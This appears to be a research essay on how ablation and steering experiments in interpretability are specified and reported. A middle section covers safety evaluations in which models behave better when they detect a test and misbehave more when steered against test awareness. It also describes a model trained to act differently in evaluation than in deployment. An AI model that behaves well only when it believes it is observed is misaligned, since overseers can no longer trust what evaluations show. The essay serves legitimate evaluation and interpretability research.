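In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), "fully ablated" means the same mean ablation with an empty circuit, so an empty circuit always scores 0. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the circuit run leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched, while the fully ablated run removes every head and MLP neuron. Suppose the full model scores 1, the fully ablated model 0.2, and the model with only its heads and early layers 0.6. An empty circuit would then get (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A careful reader can work this out because the paper describes its layers, positions and replacement values clearly, but someone who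 copies the two papers' scores into one table would miss it.

More worryingly, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) finds that using faithfulness scores to choose between two circuits of equal size can favour the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well on new data. This happened under three metrics. In the most striking cases, the worse circuit outscored a benchmark's reference circuit, whose mechanism was known. The paper cites the conditions that the intervention creates as a reason, so describing the ablation fully would not fix the ranking.

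According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Some findings depend less on these details. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, where a model must infer from examples that every sum is one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation, and a replacement chosen separately for each input. A reader who didn't know which ablation the researchers used would still draw the right conclusion.

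### Steering a model's sense of being tested

Safety evaluations also use interventions. A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in ordinary use, so a developer can steer against its internal representation of being tested and see whether it starts to misbehave.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment, which used 100 invented scenarios with a chance to misbehave. More than 80% of the time, the unsteered model wrote that it was probably being tested, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts, and four were differences between activations on paired prompts. Steering against any of the 14 reduced talk of being tested. Most gave misbehaviour rates of 0% or 1–5%, and the highest rate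 was 8–9%, still below the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with three vectors for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Steering against them moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly in the form of helping people with harmful requests. The table shows how much each card's steering section specifies:

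| Item | Sonnet 4.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | final version and an earlier snapshot | an early version, with no further identification |
| Vectors | feature labels, and the text of all four prompt pairs | description of the three concepts; prompts from an automated pipeline |
| Site | the reader must guess the layer | residual stream, all layers; the exact point within a layer is open |
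| Positions | every token | the reader must guess, or rely on earlier cards |
| Generation steps | prompt and answer, if "every token" covers both | the reader must guess |
| Strength | tuned by hand, no number, lower in multi-turn tests | 0.1, with a rule for scaling |
| Order | one vector at a time | one concept at a time, apparently at many layers |
| Baseline | no steering; ten random features | no steering; several unrelated prompt pairs |
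| Unusable answers | a classifier removed them; no count | strength set low enough to make them negligible |

The later card is more specific about strength. A value of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. But if the edit acts at every layer, the additions build up, and ten additions at strength 0.1 in the same direction would move the residual stream by that full length. A reader who doesn't know the number of layers can't compare this with steering at a single layer.

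The random features in the Sonnet experiment are a better control for some vectors than for others. Anthropic gave them the same length as the ten test-related features, and steering against them caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that steering with a vector of that length doesn't cause misbehaviour by itself. However, the four prompt-pair vectors differed in length, because Anthropic multiplied them all by the same constant. If one of them was much longer than the random features, the experiment has no control of matching length for its effect.

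The verb used to describe an intervention can also mislead. Anthropic writes that it "inhibited" the vectors, and explains that this means steering in the opposite direction. A reader who missed the explanation might delete the direction instead. If an activation has a component of 1 along the vector and the steering strength is 4, deletion leaves 0, while steering leaves −3. *PatchBench* (2026) uses names more loosely, listing AlphaSteer and AdaSteer as "activation patching methods".

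An experiment needs a rule for handling unusable answers because they can look like good results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength. An empty response doesn't mention a test and contains no harmful action, so a grader could count it as safe. Removing unusable answers can also change the result, because it shrinks the denominator. If 8 of 100 answers are bad, the rate is 8%, but it rises to 10% if a classifier discards 20 of the others.

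Even outsiders who can't rerun these experiments need the missing intervention details to judge how strong the test was. If the steering was weak, finding no misbehaviour provides little reassurance.

Steering may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering, and they detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in the fine-tuning, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. This shows that developers can't assume that steering goes undetected, though it doesn't show that models without this fine-tuning detect it.

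By September 2026, Anthropic was also relying on a method that translates activations into text. The section on model internals in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes this method and reports no steering experiment. Reading activations leaves the model unchanged, so there is no edit to record. But it doesn't show whether the decoded thought affected the behaviour, which is what researchers intervene to find out.

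An outside researcher's baseline can contain an intervention too. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would steer Fable 5 in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user, to avoid helping develop frontier models. After strong criticism, it dropped the plan within 48 hours and decided to switch visibly to a weaker model instead. Under the original plan, someone testing the model on AI research tasks could have measured a steered model and reported the scores as its normal performance.

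### A bug, a choice or a difference between models

Two intervention experiments can produce different results for three reasons. One team's code may not have done what the team intended, both teams' code may have worked as intended but used different settings, or the models may really differ.

Tim Hua, who studies this kind of steering, writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 against test awareness, as it had Sonnet 4.5. Both models talked less about being tested, but Opus 4.5's misbehaviour hardly changed.

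The steering changed what Opus said, so a hook that never ran can't explain this result. The explanation could still be an edit at the wrong layer or on only some of the tokens, or a difference in settings. Hua notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer of Opus, and suggests trying several layers at once. The Sonnet card gives no layer number, so readers can't tell whether the two experiments steered different layers.

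Hua leans towards thinking the difference between the models is real. Sonnet's training included prompts that resembled the test scenarios, while Opus's did not, so Opus's good behaviour may depend less on the thought that it is being tested. The Sonnet card contains a cleaner comparison that also suggests training matters. Anthropic repeated its experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet, and misbehaviour rose more than in the final version. Two snapshots of one model have the same layers, so fewer settings could differ by accident.

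A team with access could separate the explanations by running both recipes on both models and logging the actual change to the activations in every run. A log that doesn't match the requested change indicates a bug. If the logs match and the weak effect appears whenever the team uses the Opus recipe, the settings are responsible. If it appears in Opus under both recipes, the models probably differ.

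Using the same intervention settings on two models doesn't guarantee the same test, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* finds that the layers most responsive to steering are scattered in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. After fine-tuning on example answers, fewer layers respond. Steering layer 20 in two models could therefore target a responsive layer in one but not in the other. This also makes it hard to interpret a single contrast like the one in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). Steering towards test awareness made some models carry out more harmful tasks, while steering away from it doubled the harmful tasks Qwen3 carried out. Testing a range of layers and strengths in each model would give stronger evidence that the models really differ.

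It also helps to try the recipe on a model whose correct response is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed even during evaluation. If a recipe fails on this model, a null result from the same recipe on another model is weak evidence.

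### Corrections traced to intervention bugs

None of the studies in this section traces a changed finding to a leaked hook, an overwritten tensor or a similar coding error. The clearest documented correction, the one for the three search algorithms, resulted mainly from a mismatch between two legitimate kinds of ablation. Neither Dumas's warning about the tuple change nor the release notes for circuit-tracer's fixes name a paper whose conclusion changed.

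That is weak evidence about how common such errors are. A leaked hook leaves no trace in a published paper, and a team that finds one before publication reruns the experiment. After publication, a failed replication could easily look like another case of sensitivity to settings, especially if the original paper left those settings out. Someone could also make the reverse mistake and blame a bug for a difference that comes from an undocumented choice.

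### Choices that no interface can settle

One could reply that most of these disagreements have little to do with software. The researcher has to decide whether the IOI circuit should include the part of the model that works out that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if it should and mean ablation if it shouldn't. Either takes a single line in any of the libraries, but no library can determine which question the researcher means to ask.

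The history of these studies supports the reply. Miller and colleagues could fill in all six choices for all seven papers, so the information existed, although they thank one of the earlier researchers for help understanding and reproducing that work. The scores disagreed because the experiments measured different things under the same name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, find no consensus on how to ablate, and they add another option, a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's performance.

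*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to check its circuits as a compromise, because even one condition of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, was much harder to satisfy. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. The paper argues that mean ablation is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better, and checks that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance. Readers could not disagree with this reasoning if the paper had said only that it "validated" the circuits.

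An interface can still make the choice visible. It could require a dataset for every mean ablation and a direction for every patch. It can also make alternatives easy to try. Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library supports zero, mean and resample ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value to the model.

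When alternative interventions are easy to run, a researcher could try many and publish the highest score. Three replacement values, two kinds of component and two ways of handling positions already give 12 scores for one circuit. Software can log all 12 runs, but the researcher has to say which one answers the question, preferably before seeing the scores.
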